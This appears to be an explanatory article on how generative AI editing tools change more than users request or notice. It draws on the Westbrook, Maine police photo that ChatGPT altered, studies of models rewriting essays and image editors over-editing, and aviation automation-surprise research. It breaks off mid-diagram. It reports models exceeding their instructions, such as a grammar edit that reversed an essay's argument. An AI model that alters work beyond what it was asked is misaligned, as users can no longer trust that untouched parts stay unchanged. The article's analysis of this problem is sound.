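# How users can know what a generative AI feature changed in their work

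## What does it mean for an AI tool to change more than the user thinks?

Generative AI features use a trained model to produce new text, images or sound. Software companies now build them into programs that people have long used for ordinary editing, such as photo apps, word processors and email clients. When someone asks one of these programs to resize a picture or correct a paragraph, it may also change other parts of the work without their knowing. Well before generative AI existed, researchers were studying how people lose track of what an automatic system is doing for them, often in aircraft cockpits. The evidence on AI editing tools is newer and more mixed. It consists of laboratory experiments, measurements of the tools, and incidents that news organisations have documented, including one in Westbrook, Maine, in 2025.

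### The Westbrook photograph

On June 24, 2025, Westbrook police raided a home and seized about 61 grams of fentanyl and 23 grams of methamphetamine. An officer photographed the drugs, then used what the department later called "a photoshop app" to add the department's patch and identify Westbrook as the arresting agency. The officer sent the result to an administrator of the department's Facebook page, who posted it on June 29, according to Reed in *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs*.

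The Sun Journal reported that hundreds of commenters criticised the picture, many of them pointing to malformed text and muddled lines. Shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, the department replied in a second post: "this is NOT an AI-generated photo." It suggested that the packaging was probably foreign and that its maker might have used AI to produce a knock-off. By early afternoon the department had deleted both posts. At 12:50 p.m., just under 42 hours after the picture first went up, it admitted the alteration and published the original. Captain Steven Goldberg then told reporters that the app was ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which can also produce images.

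The two versions of the photo differ in many places. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" on the packaging had become unreadable, some packages had shrunk and other pieces of evidence had disappeared. The Daily Dot's *Maine police department caught using AI to doctor "drug bust" photo* adds that stickers and a rubber band were gone. Goldberg also mentioned a spoon and a case to a local broadcaster and said "we don't have a good explanation why," according to the Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust*.

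"None of us caught it or realized it," the department wrote. It explained that morning's denial by saying that officers had seen drug materials with gibberish lettering before and assumed the garbled text in this photo was also real (Boston.com, *Maine police department apologizes for AI-doctored evidence photo*, 2025).

Anyone can check the list of alterations, because the department published the photographs side by side. But only the department's word supports the claim that nobody noticed, and some commenters called the denial a lie. It seems more likely to have been an honest mistake, because such an emphatic denial made little sense while an officer still held the original, and the department later invited journalists to inspect the evidence itself. It is unclear from the news reports whether whoever wrote the denial had first asked the officer how the patch got into the picture. A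 single incident can show that this kind of mistake happens, but not how often.

### Requested, actual and believed change

It helps to compare the work before and after the tool ran and sort all the differences into three sets.

The requested change is what the user asked for or would accept as part of the request. In Westbrook this was the patch, and presumably a little shading around it. The actual change is everything that differs between the two versions. The believed change is what the user thinks differs. Belief includes what a person takes for granted. For example, an officer who never thinks about the packages still assumes they look as they did on the countertop.

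Two kinds of failure follow by subtraction:

- unrequested change = actual change − requested change
- unnoticed change = actual change − believed change

The Westbrook officer apparently believed that the app had made only the requested change. The unrequested changes and the unnoticed changes were therefore the same: the lettering, the shrunken packages and the missing items. That makes the two failures easy to confuse. On Tuesday, the officer showed Goldberg the original and they both saw the inconsistencies. The officer then knew about the lettering and the missing items, so almost nothing remained unnoticed. But all the unrequested changes were still in the image, and only going back to the original could remove them.

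A tool can also make unrequested changes that the user notices. In *How to preserve images during edits?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes having an almost finished image and asking for a simple edit, "Add one person here." The model may respond by altering the background, moving objects and changing the lighting. This user sees the changes and is annoyed by them, but lacks control over the tool.

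Less obviously, a tool can do only what the user asked and still change more than the user thinks. Suppose a writer asks a tool to correct the grammar of a thirty-page document. The tool makes 200 corrections, all of which the writer would have approved, but the writer notices only about fifty on a quick read and doesn't know about the other 150. This is often harmless, but it matters when the writer has to answer for the text, for instance by assuring a co-author that a particular section is untouched.

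So the remedies differ too. A developer can reduce unrequested change by making the tool leave more of the work alone, but even a tool that never exceeded its instructions would leave the writer's 150 corrections unseen. A good display of changes would reveal those corrections, yet it would do nothing to stop the model from redrawing the forum user's background. (A user can also be wrong in the opposite direction and believe in a change that never took place, such as the removal of a name that is still legible.)

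What a person thinks a tool changed depends on what that person knows at the time. The officer knew that an app had handled the photograph, but the administrator who posted it may not have. The commenters had never seen the original, so they inferred an alteration from traces in the finished picture, such as garbled text and what PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* calls an unnatural sheen. Such traces reveal only some changes. Someone had to compare two versions to find the missing items, because a countertop with fewer packages on it still looks ordinary.

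### Generative and ordinary edits

In a generative edit, a model produces new text, pixels or sound, whereas an ordinary edit only moves, deletes or adjusts what was already there. A crop, for example, discards everything outside a rectangle and leaves the pixels inside it unchanged. A brightness adjustment applies one rule to the whole image, such as multiplying each pixel's value by 1.2, up to the file format's maximum.

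The brightness example shows that the amount of change is a poor guide to whether a tool changed more than the user thinks. Brightening alters nearly every pixel, far more than pasting a small logo into a corner does, but a user who knows nothing of the arithmetic can still say that the picture got lighter. That short description covers the whole change, so what the user believes changed matches what did. The Westbrook photograph has no such description, so one has to go through it item by item to say what changed. Ordinary edits can also destroy information. A crop may cut off something important, and heavy brightening turns pale areas blank. But a user can foresee these losses because they follow from the command.

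If the officer had pasted the patch in with a conventional image editor, it would have changed only the pixels beneath it. The officer could also have avoided software by placing a real badge next to the seized items, which Westbrook police usually did, according to PetaPixel.

Police in Vancouver, Canada, edited one photograph in two ways to hide the names of the accused. In June 2026 they posted a picture of seized drugs and cash that carried a "made with AI" label on the social network X, Steacy (2026) reports in *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash*. A spokesperson said the department had used software to edit out the names, but the image also appeared to show $50 bills marked "20". The department replaced it with the original, cropped to leave out the names, which could not change the numbers on the banknotes.

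Sources disagree about whether the Westbrook picture was edited or generated. The department maintained in its apology that the photo was edited with AI, not generated. PetaPixel argues that ChatGPT treats an uploaded picture as a prompt, so the output is effectively a new image, however similar it looks. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), which announced the generator that became ChatGPT's default three months before the incident, describes "transforming uploaded images or using them as visual inspiration," which somewhat supports PetaPixel's view. The Express Tribune reports that OpenAI acknowledged that an edit to one part of an image may unintentionally alter other areas. "Edited" describes what the officer intended, but "generated" seems a more accurate description of how the pixels were produced. The department's first denial went wrong partly because "AI-generated"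 suggested a picture that someone had made up from nothing.

### Mental models, modes and surprise

Research on automation offers a vocabulary for how people come to hold such beliefs, and the caps lock key illustrates most of it.

A mental model is a person's working idea of a system. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a functional model, which covers what the system does and how to use it, from a structural model, which also covers how the system works. Someone with a functional model of caps lock knows that letters come out as capitals until they press the key again. A structural model adds that the computer stores a setting and applies it only to letter keys, which is why the number row behaves as usual. Goldberg said no one in the Westbrook department knew that the chatbot could alter images as it did, which is a gap in the functional model.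 To avoid the mistake, the officers needed to know that a request to add one thing to an image can alter other parts of it, but they did not need to understand how image generation works.

A mode is a state of a system that determines what a given action does. The A key, for example, types a capital letter when caps lock is on and a small letter when it is off. A mode error occurs when a user acts as if the system were in one mode while it is in another, such as by typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the current configuration and a system that responds to the same input differently depending on that configuration. The chapter therefore treats mode errors as a breakdown between person and machine rather than the fault of either alone.

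Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active and what the system will do next in it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define it as a supervisor's ability "to track and to anticipate the behavior of automated systems." Caps lock on a desktop keyboard is easy to track because it changes only when the user presses it. A phone keyboard that switches to capitals by itself at the start of a sentence is harder to track, as people discover when they enter a case-sensitive username. Sarter and Woods see this kind of automatic switching as the main reason highly automated systems require mode awareness. They attribute pilots' lapses in mode awareness to faulty mental models and unclear indications of what the automation is doing.

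The term "automation surprise" comes from aviation, but Barshi defines it without reference to aircraft, as automation behaving in ways that its operator, or rather its supervisor, did not anticipate. For example, a typist who hasn't noticed that caps lock is on looks up from the keyboard and finds a whole line in capitals. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the surprise as the end of a longer process, which starts when what the user thinks the system is set to do no longer matches what it is doing. Flight crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour and seldom from the displays. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the system's activity is weak.

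The Westbrook case clearly meets the last two conditions but only partly meets the first, because the officer did give an instruction and the app went beyond it. It also differs from the cockpit example because a saved photograph stops changing, while an aircraft that flies through its target altitude keeps producing evidence that something is wrong. If strangers had not complained about the lettering, the police might never have been surprised.

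The officer in Westbrook seems to have brought the expectations of a photo editor to a chatbot. This was not a mode error in the strict sense either, because the officer did not confuse two states of one program. A strict mode error can happen when a single program offers both kinds of edit through the same gesture. For example, a crop tool might let the user drag the frame past the edge of the picture. One setting leaves the extra area blank, and another fills it with invented scenery. A user who has forgotten the setting makes the usual movement and adds invented scenery to the picture by mistake.

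### Which user this concerns

The user in question chose a familiar command, such as a crop, a retouch, a grammar fix or an added logo, and did not expect new content. The forum user who asked for one more person in a scene, by contrast, wanted the model to invent something and judges how well it did so. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would have said beforehand that the result would contain anything new. The officer would presumably have said that it would contain the patch and nothing else new. The difference depends on what someone expects of a given command and has little to do with skill, so the same person can be in both positions on the same day.

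The Westbrook officer is a borderline member of the first group, because the officer opened an app that many people know is an AI product. Someone who presses a button that has been in the same menu for years has even less reason to suspect that a model will produce new material.

A person who asked for generation can often judge the result from the output alone, but a person who asked for an ordinary edit needs the earlier version to check whether everything else stayed the same. Westbrook could correct itself within about two hours of its denial because the officer still had the original photograph.

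## How much do generative tools change beyond what was asked?

How much a user needs to check after an edit depends on how the tool made it. Some tools copy everything outside the edited part from the original, so it cannot change. Others regenerate the whole work, and the parts the user never mentioned stay the same only if the model reproduces them accurately.

### Rewriting a text or patching it

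A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone asks it to fix a paragraph, the software joins the original text and the instruction into one prompt, and the model generates the edited version one token at a time. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, express this as a product of probabilities:

p(edited text) = p(y₁ | original, instruction) × p(y₂ | original, instruction, y₁) × p(y₃ | original, instruction, y₁, y₂) × …

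Here y₁ is the first token of the edited text, y₂ the second, and so on. The original text influences every probability, but the formula doesn't force any token to match it, even in a sentence the user did not mention. Models are good at copying, but small error rates add up over a long passage. If a model copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a 1,000-token passage perfectly in only about 37% of attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

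The alternative is a patch, which contains only the changes. To correct "The results was clear" in a long report, for example, the model returns that sentence and its replacement, and ordinary software makes the swap. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for program code. The model quotes a piece of the original that is long enough to be unique, and the software finds it, replaces it and leaves the rest alone. If the software finds no match, or more than one, the patch fails. The software can report that failure, whereas a stray change in a rewritten document produces no error message.

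A patch leaves every character outside it unchanged, but the replacement text can contain any words. A patch can also affect what the unchanged text means. For example, changing the definitions on page 2 of a contract can change what page 9 requires.

Some patch formats are hard for models to write correctly. Cheng and colleagues trained a small coding model on several formats and counted how often its first attempt at a task passed the tests. It passed on 57.1% of tasks when it rewrote all the code, but on only 14% to 38% with formats that locate changes by line number, because models are bad at producing exact line numbers. Quoting a few lines of context instead raised the rate to 54.4%, and replacing whole functions raised it to 57.3%, about the same as rewriting all the code.

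But replacing a whole function means regenerating its unchanged lines, so the guarantee covers less of the code. The researchers also trained the model to switch to a full rewrite whenever that would be shorter, and the guarantee does not apply to full rewrites. Cheng and colleagues say full rewriting increases the risk of unintended modifications, but they cite earlier work for this, and their own test scores do not measure it.

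A user cannot always tell whether a writing tool rewrote the full text or made separate corrections, because software can compare a full rewrite with the original and present the differences as if they were separate corrections.

### Redrawing, masking and extending a picture

The image equivalent of a full rewrite is for the model to generate a whole new picture from the original and the instruction, so any pixel may change. If a user asks for a logo in one corner of a photo of a table, the model also has to redraw the table, the objects on it and any lettering. Many image models also work on a compressed version of the picture, which can alter fine texture even where the objects stay the same.

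Some tools let the user mark an area, called a mask, where the change should go. In the strict version of this design, the software restores the original pixels everywhere else:

result = mask × generated picture + (1 − mask) × original

The mask equals 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, so the formula keeps the original image exactly as it was outside that area, unless the software blurs the mask's edge or saves the file in a format that discards detail.

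In the loose version, the mask only guides the edit. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes masking in its GPT Image models as "entirely prompt-based" and warns that the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. Someone who paints over one object could easily assume that the tool has locked everything else. The app's developer can add that protection afterwards by pasting the approved edit into the original, which OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends if part of the image must stay identical to the pixel. In Westbrook, this would have meant pasting only the corner with the police patch from ChatGPT's output onto the officer's photograph.

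Strict masking may block changes that the user wants outside the marked area. For example, a lamp added to a dark room should light up the wall behind it, but a mask drawn tightly around the lamp prevents this. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer loose masking.

A tool can also extend a picture beyond its frame. The software places the original on a larger canvas and the model fills the empty margin, so the margin acts as the mask. If the software restores the original pixels, comparing the area both versions share will show no difference, even though the extended picture includes things that were never in front of the camera.

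### What three models did to student essays

Some of the most detailed evidence on text comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with people and a separate test of how models edit existing essays.

In the experiment, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Based on their own estimates and the chat records, 28 of those 55 generated less than 40% of their text with it, while the other 27 relied on it heavily. Another model classified the essays, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though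 they were about as satisfied with them. The lighter users' essays resembled those written without AI.

Access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have used it more, which would explain some of the difference. The heavy users also let the model write much of the essay, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when someone only wants a correction.

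The essay test comes closer to that situation. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students had each written an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both with and without the expert's comments. They used five kinds of instruction:

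- general: revise the essay
- minimal: rewrite the essay at a similar word count
- grammar: revise the essay for grammar
- completion: finish the essay from its first paragraph
- expansion: add detail and depth

The models generally changed the essays more than the students did in their own revisions, and they changed different essays in similar ways. For instance, they used more adjectives and fewer pronouns, which made the writing more formal and less personal.

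One grammar edit by Claude shows how much a correction can change. The student had originally ended by arguing that America might not be ready for self-driving cars.

| Student's draft | After the grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "lingering tension" | tension that would "last until production costs are reduced" | adds a claim about costs |
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | reverses the comparison |
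| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | removes the doubt |
| (nothing) | "until we can implement them efficiently" | adds a condition |

The student argued against self-driving cars because their advantages are no greater than their disadvantages. The edit swapped "advantages" and "disadvantages", so the sentence now gives a reason for self-driving cars but still concludes against them. The edit also dropped "perhaps", which turned a cautious opinion into a flat statement.

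None of these four changes fixes a grammatical mistake. The expert's comments, if the model had them for this edit, might explain the added material about costs but would hardly explain the reversal. A patch would not have prevented it, because the reversal fits inside a single sentence.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, even under the grammar and minimal instructions. They support this with examples rather than a count, so the actual frequency is unknown.

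### What the shift in meaning measures

The researchers did measure a shift in sentence embeddings across all the essays. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and similar texts get similar lists. The shift is how much the list differs between the draft and the edited version. To plot the results, the researchers reduced each list to the two dimensions that captured the most variation.

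The instruction made a large difference to the result. With one embedding model, MiniLM, and no expert comments, the figures were:

| Model | "Grammar" | "Minimal" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.039 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.051 | 0.240 |

The "minimal" label is misleading. The study's main text describes these edits as only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix was to rewrite the essay. Large differences from the drafts are therefore unsurprising and hardly unrequested.

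The grammar instruction is a fairer test, but the expert's comments complicate it. Measured with a second embedding model, whose numbers are not comparable with those in the table, grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 when the models did not see the comments. When they did, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so some of the extra change was arguably part of the request, even though the instruction was to correct the grammar.

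Embeddings reflect a text's topic, vocabulary and style as well as its claims. If an editor replaced every casual word in an essay with a formal one, the embedding could move a long way while the argument stayed the same. Swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence could reverse its meaning but might barely move the embedding, because nearly all the words remain. A large shift in a common direction is good evidence that the models rewrote the essays systematically, but the size of a shift does not show whether they changed the students' opinions.

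All three models were small, inexpensive versions, and their makers have since released more capable ones that might follow a grammar instruction much more closely. The study shows that a model asked to correct grammar can also change the argument, but its numbers don't reliably indicate how often current tools do this.

### How well image editors preserve the rest of a picture

To measure unrequested change in a picture, researchers have to separate it from the change the user wanted. The standard similarity scores compare the whole result with the original, so they penalise a correct edit as much as accidental damage, as *Agent Banana* (2026) explains. *Agent Banana* scores only the pixels that differ by less than an automatically chosen threshold, but a large accidental change, such as a missing package, can exceed the threshold and be left out of the score. *DLEBench* (2026) instead covers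 the object named in the instruction with a white patch and asks an AI judge to compare everything around it.

Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, do without a judge. Their program draws simple shapes, writes an instruction with exactly one right answer, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right, and computes the correct picture. It then knows which pixels should change and which should stay. The score for each task is:

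score = correctly edited ÷ (correctly edited + incorrectly edited + wrongly altered)

"Incorrectly edited" pixels lie inside the area that should change, and "wrongly altered" pixels lie outside it. The score is an average over 11 levels of strictness, from requiring an exact colour match to allowing a difference people can see at a glance.

A model can score low even when almost all of the picture is correct. Suppose an instruction requires changing 1,000 pixels in a picture of about a million. A model that gets all 1,000 right but also alters 4,000 others scores 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20%, although more than 99% of the pixels are correct.

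Google's Nano Banana 2 scored highest of the 11 models across 1,920 tasks, at 17.1%, with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 close behind. The table gives percentage scores for both models and the first Nano Banana on some operations that any conventional image editor performs exactly.

| Operation | Nano Banana | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a shape | 38.2 | 45.8 | 50.6 |
| Recolouring | 7.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 |
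| Cropping | 9.5 | 19.1 | 28.5 |
| Moving a shape | 9.6 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Scaling a shape | 4.6 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| All 20 operations | 11.1 | 17.1 | 16.3 |

The newer Google model is much better at recolouring than its predecessor but no better at scaling. These scores combine two failures, making the requested edit badly and damaging the rest of the image, but Xu and colleagues separately list a pervasive tendency to edit too much among their main findings. Their test covers only models that produce the pixels themselves and excludes systems that pass the edit to conventional software. A photo app that sends a crop request to its old cropping code would avoid the problem.

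Photographs of people are closer to what most users edit. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six models on 1,066 celebrity portraits. Each portrait was edited four times in a row, with edits such as a new hair colour followed by a hat. The researchers recorded eight attributes before and after each edit, including hairstyle, beard, glasses and the direction of the head. They counted an over-edit when an attribute not named in the instruction changed.

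The models produced 25 over-edits per 100 instructions on average. One edit can contain several over-edits, so the share of edits affected may be below a quarter. The eight attributes leave out backgrounds, lighting and skin, so the total number of unrequested changes is probably higher. A common over-edit was a new hair colour when the instruction asked only for a new hairstyle. Almost all the models made more over-edits on portraits of dark-skinned men and of older people.

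Nair and colleagues also used face-recognition software to compare the edited portraits with other photographs of the same celebrity. Most models preserved more than 70% of the person's facial identity by this measure. This is a weaker standard than leaving the face unchanged, because a face can remain recognisable while its details change. AI judges can also be lenient. In one example, a judge gave 0.8 out of 1 to an edit that made an unrequested change to the person's hair colour, although the score was supposed to penalise such changes.

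Neither test covers lettering that the user did not mention, which gave the Westbrook photograph away. PaintBench uses plain shapes, and the portraits contain little text. OpenAI still lists precise text placement and clarity among the weaknesses of its image models.

Newer editors do better on the whole. *MIEScore* (2026), which tests edits that combine material from several pictures, found that GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image were the most stable at preserving features of the source images. OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2.5, which it describes as better at precise editing and at preserving the subject, and then GPT-Image-2.6. Its guidance for 2.5 nevertheless warns that repeated edits can change details the user meant to keep. The 2.6 guide demonstrates a request to turn one vase blue and leave the rest of a kitchen alone. Both versions of the model recoloured the vase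 correctly, but the guide still tells developers to compare the rest of the picture with the original. (Repeated editing is a larger problem for AI agents that work on a document over a long task.)

### Why tools go beyond the request

A tool's design determines whether it can make stray changes, but not how often it makes them. Zeng and colleagues trained a small language model on targeted edits and scored its output by word overlap with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.92, although the model still generated every token anew. Part of this gain may come from making the requested edits better, and the reference answers were machine-made edits of the same kind as the training examples. Still, the size of the gain suggests that a model can learn to copy text much more faithfully even when its design doesn't guarantee that the text will stay unchanged.

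Developers can also adjust an existing model's design. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) adds a step that identifies the region an instruction refers to and protects the rest of the image. On one image editor, this raised consistency scores by 1.04 points for other objects and 0.48 points for the background.

A second cause is that people usually say what they want changed but not what should stay the same. OpenAI advises developers to write "change only X" and to list the details to preserve. Its sample prompt for changing a woman's clothes lists her face, skin tone, body shape, pose, expression and hairstyle, as well as the background, camera angle and framing, as details to keep. Someone used to conventional photo editing tools has no reason to write such a list, because those tools would leave these details unchanged.

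Software may also fill in what the user left out. When a developer uses OpenAI's image tool through a chat model, the chat model automatically rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a request for a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter and adds a "warm, heartwarming style". Developers can retrieve the rewritten prompt, but their users see it only if the developers display it.

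Vague requests cannot explain everything. The PaintBench instructions have only one correct answer, and the best model still scored 17.1%.

Training may also push models' edits in a particular direction. Companies train chat models partly on human ratings, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this rewards text that most readers find convincing, whether or not it is what the writer meant. A model trained this way might rewrite an essay to be more convincing when the writer wanted only the commas fixed. This would help explain why models from three companies shifted the essays in the same direction. But those models may also have learned from similar texts, and the researchers did not compare any model before and after this kind of training, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

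In the portrait study, the training data is the more likely cause. Nair and colleagues attribute patterns such as the changed hair colours to spurious correlations. If a certain haircut mostly appears with blond hair in the training pictures, a model may also make the hair blond when the user asks only for the haircut. Training can also help prevent unrequested changes. *CoCoEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its output, to keep the unedited regions of a picture consistent.

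## What did aviation research find about operators who lose track of automation?

Airline pilots had trouble keeping track of automation decades before photo apps added generative AI. In the 1980s, airlines were flying aircraft whose computers could follow a whole route, and researchers began asking pilots what surprised them about the automation. The research shows how highly trained people misjudge a system they use every working day.

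### Many modes, some of which change by themselves

Most of these studies concern the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner from just after takeoff until landing. On a Boeing 737-300, pilots can type an entire route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit, then press a button to make the aircraft follow it. They can also dial a single target, such as a new altitude, into a panel and select a mode to reach it. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active. Sarter and Woods count at least five ways of changing altitude alone. A typical airliner has about 25 modes (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Autoflight Audit*).

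Pilots can't keep track of the mode just by remembering which buttons they pressed, because the system also changes modes by itself. Woods and Sarter say these indirect mode changes result from sensed conditions, the system's internal logic or its interpretation of a pilot's input.

Some indirect changes are routine, such as the switch from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches its target. Others protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects a climb rate so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the 737's system stops holding that rate and switches to a mode that maintains a safe speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls.

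A pilot's own action can also change the mode unexpectedly. Sarter and Woods cite this as a factor in the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India. If an A320 pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the system also entered "open descent" mode, in which the engines go to idle and the system ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. They infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to its previous target, and so did not expect a mode change or check the display for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

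### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. The respondents had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average, yet 45% agreed that its flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand.

Of the reports that described particular surprises, 28 concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 38 concerned how the system calculates and flies a vertical path. In one common example, a crew reduced the cruising speed, but the system did not carry the new speed over to its descent settings, so the aircraft sped up instead of slowing down when the descent began. Another 54 reports arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry.

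Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

Sarter and Woods then built a simulator experiment around the reported problems. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded what the pilots did. The researchers asked the pilots questions during quiet parts of the flight.

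Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on questions about less common situations:

| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 included the necessary step of disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Which throttle modes will the display show during takeoff? | 5 named both |
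| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude |
| How do you leave the automatic approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| What happens if you select too steep a climb rate? | 9 knew |

Answers to the first question, about aborting a takeoff, show how a gap in knowledge could become dangerous. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of them realised their mistake, and two others said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case. Some pilots could describe how the automatic throttle works but failed to apply that knowledge to the aborted takeoff, a problem that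 Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

The last question in the table concerns the protective mode change described above. None of the six trainees knew about it, and five of the 14 experienced pilots didn't either.

The experiment also included a failure that the pilots had to notice themselves. During the final descent, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the related markings vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display. The researchers did not time them exactly. An airliner normally covers its last 3,000 feet in about four minutes. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a marking is a poor way to signal a fault. Westbrook police apparently overlooked missing items in much the same way.

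Several pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods explain that pilots can get through years of ordinary flights with a few familiar methods, so they rarely face a situation that exposes what they don't know.

The researchers chose the situations because earlier pilots had struggled with them, so these failure rates do not apply to a normal flight. Many results also come from answers to questions, and a pilot might act better or worse in a real emergency than those answers suggest. But the experiment shows that experienced professionals can operate a system well every day without being able to predict what it will do next.

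### How crews discover a mistake

Crews mostly discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, so they might not realise that something is wrong until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they may have little time to correct the problem.

Rosenkrans quotes a typical report from the captain of a Boeing 737-700 in 2007. The aircraft was turning to a new heading when it hit turbulence from another plane, and its steering mode changed. Neither pilot noticed the change or saw that the aircraft had turned too far. They found out when air traffic control sent a correction. By then they were about 70 degrees off course.

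Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 234 reports of surprising automation among those that airline crews filed with a US safety database in 2012. In 149 of them (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. An unexpected mode change was itself the surprise in only ten cases. Pilots were the first to notice 78% of the problems, but air traffic controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did.

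These figures probably exaggerate the pattern. A pilot who sees a wrong mode on the display and corrects it at once has little reason to file a report, so the database will contain few such cases. A simulator experiment published in 2007 did not rely on pilots' reports and found a similar pattern. Researchers tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes.

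Some of the pilots looked at a mode indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this experiment to show that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it. A pilot can also know something without having looked directly at it. Eye tracking can therefore show that a pilot looked at the mode display, but further evidence, such as the pilot's next action, is needed to tell whether the pilot understood it.

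Boeing's displays draw a green box around a mode when it changes, but the company's researchers reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30–40% of these changes. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, yet 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

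### How common surprises are

The best estimate from ordinary flying is that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts based this estimate on a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The typical respondent flew 28 times a month, so three a year is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same survey in *Models of Automation Surprise*. In 90% of the surprises, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. The pilots discovered the surprise themselves in 89% of cases. A warning system alerted them in 7%, a colleague in 5%, and air traffic control in none.

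Controllers played a larger part in the safety database, where they noticed 20% of the problems before the pilots did or at the same time. This is probably because the survey asked about each pilot's most recent surprise, however trivial, while crews tend to file safety reports about more serious events. The survey also relied on volunteers and their memories, and it could not count misunderstandings that nobody discovered.

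### Two states that look the same

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) formally describes one source of these mistakes, using an incident that happened to Degani. In slow highway traffic on a rainy night, Degani set the car's cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was still engaged. On the exit ramp, Degani released the pedal and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again with a jolt, and Degani lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

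The diagram shows the relevant states. It leaves out what happens when the driver brakes or switches the system off.

```
READY (cruise control on, driver controls the speed)
   |
   |  driver presses "set speed" at 40 mph
   v
HOLDING (cruise control keeps the car at 40 mph)
   |                                 ^
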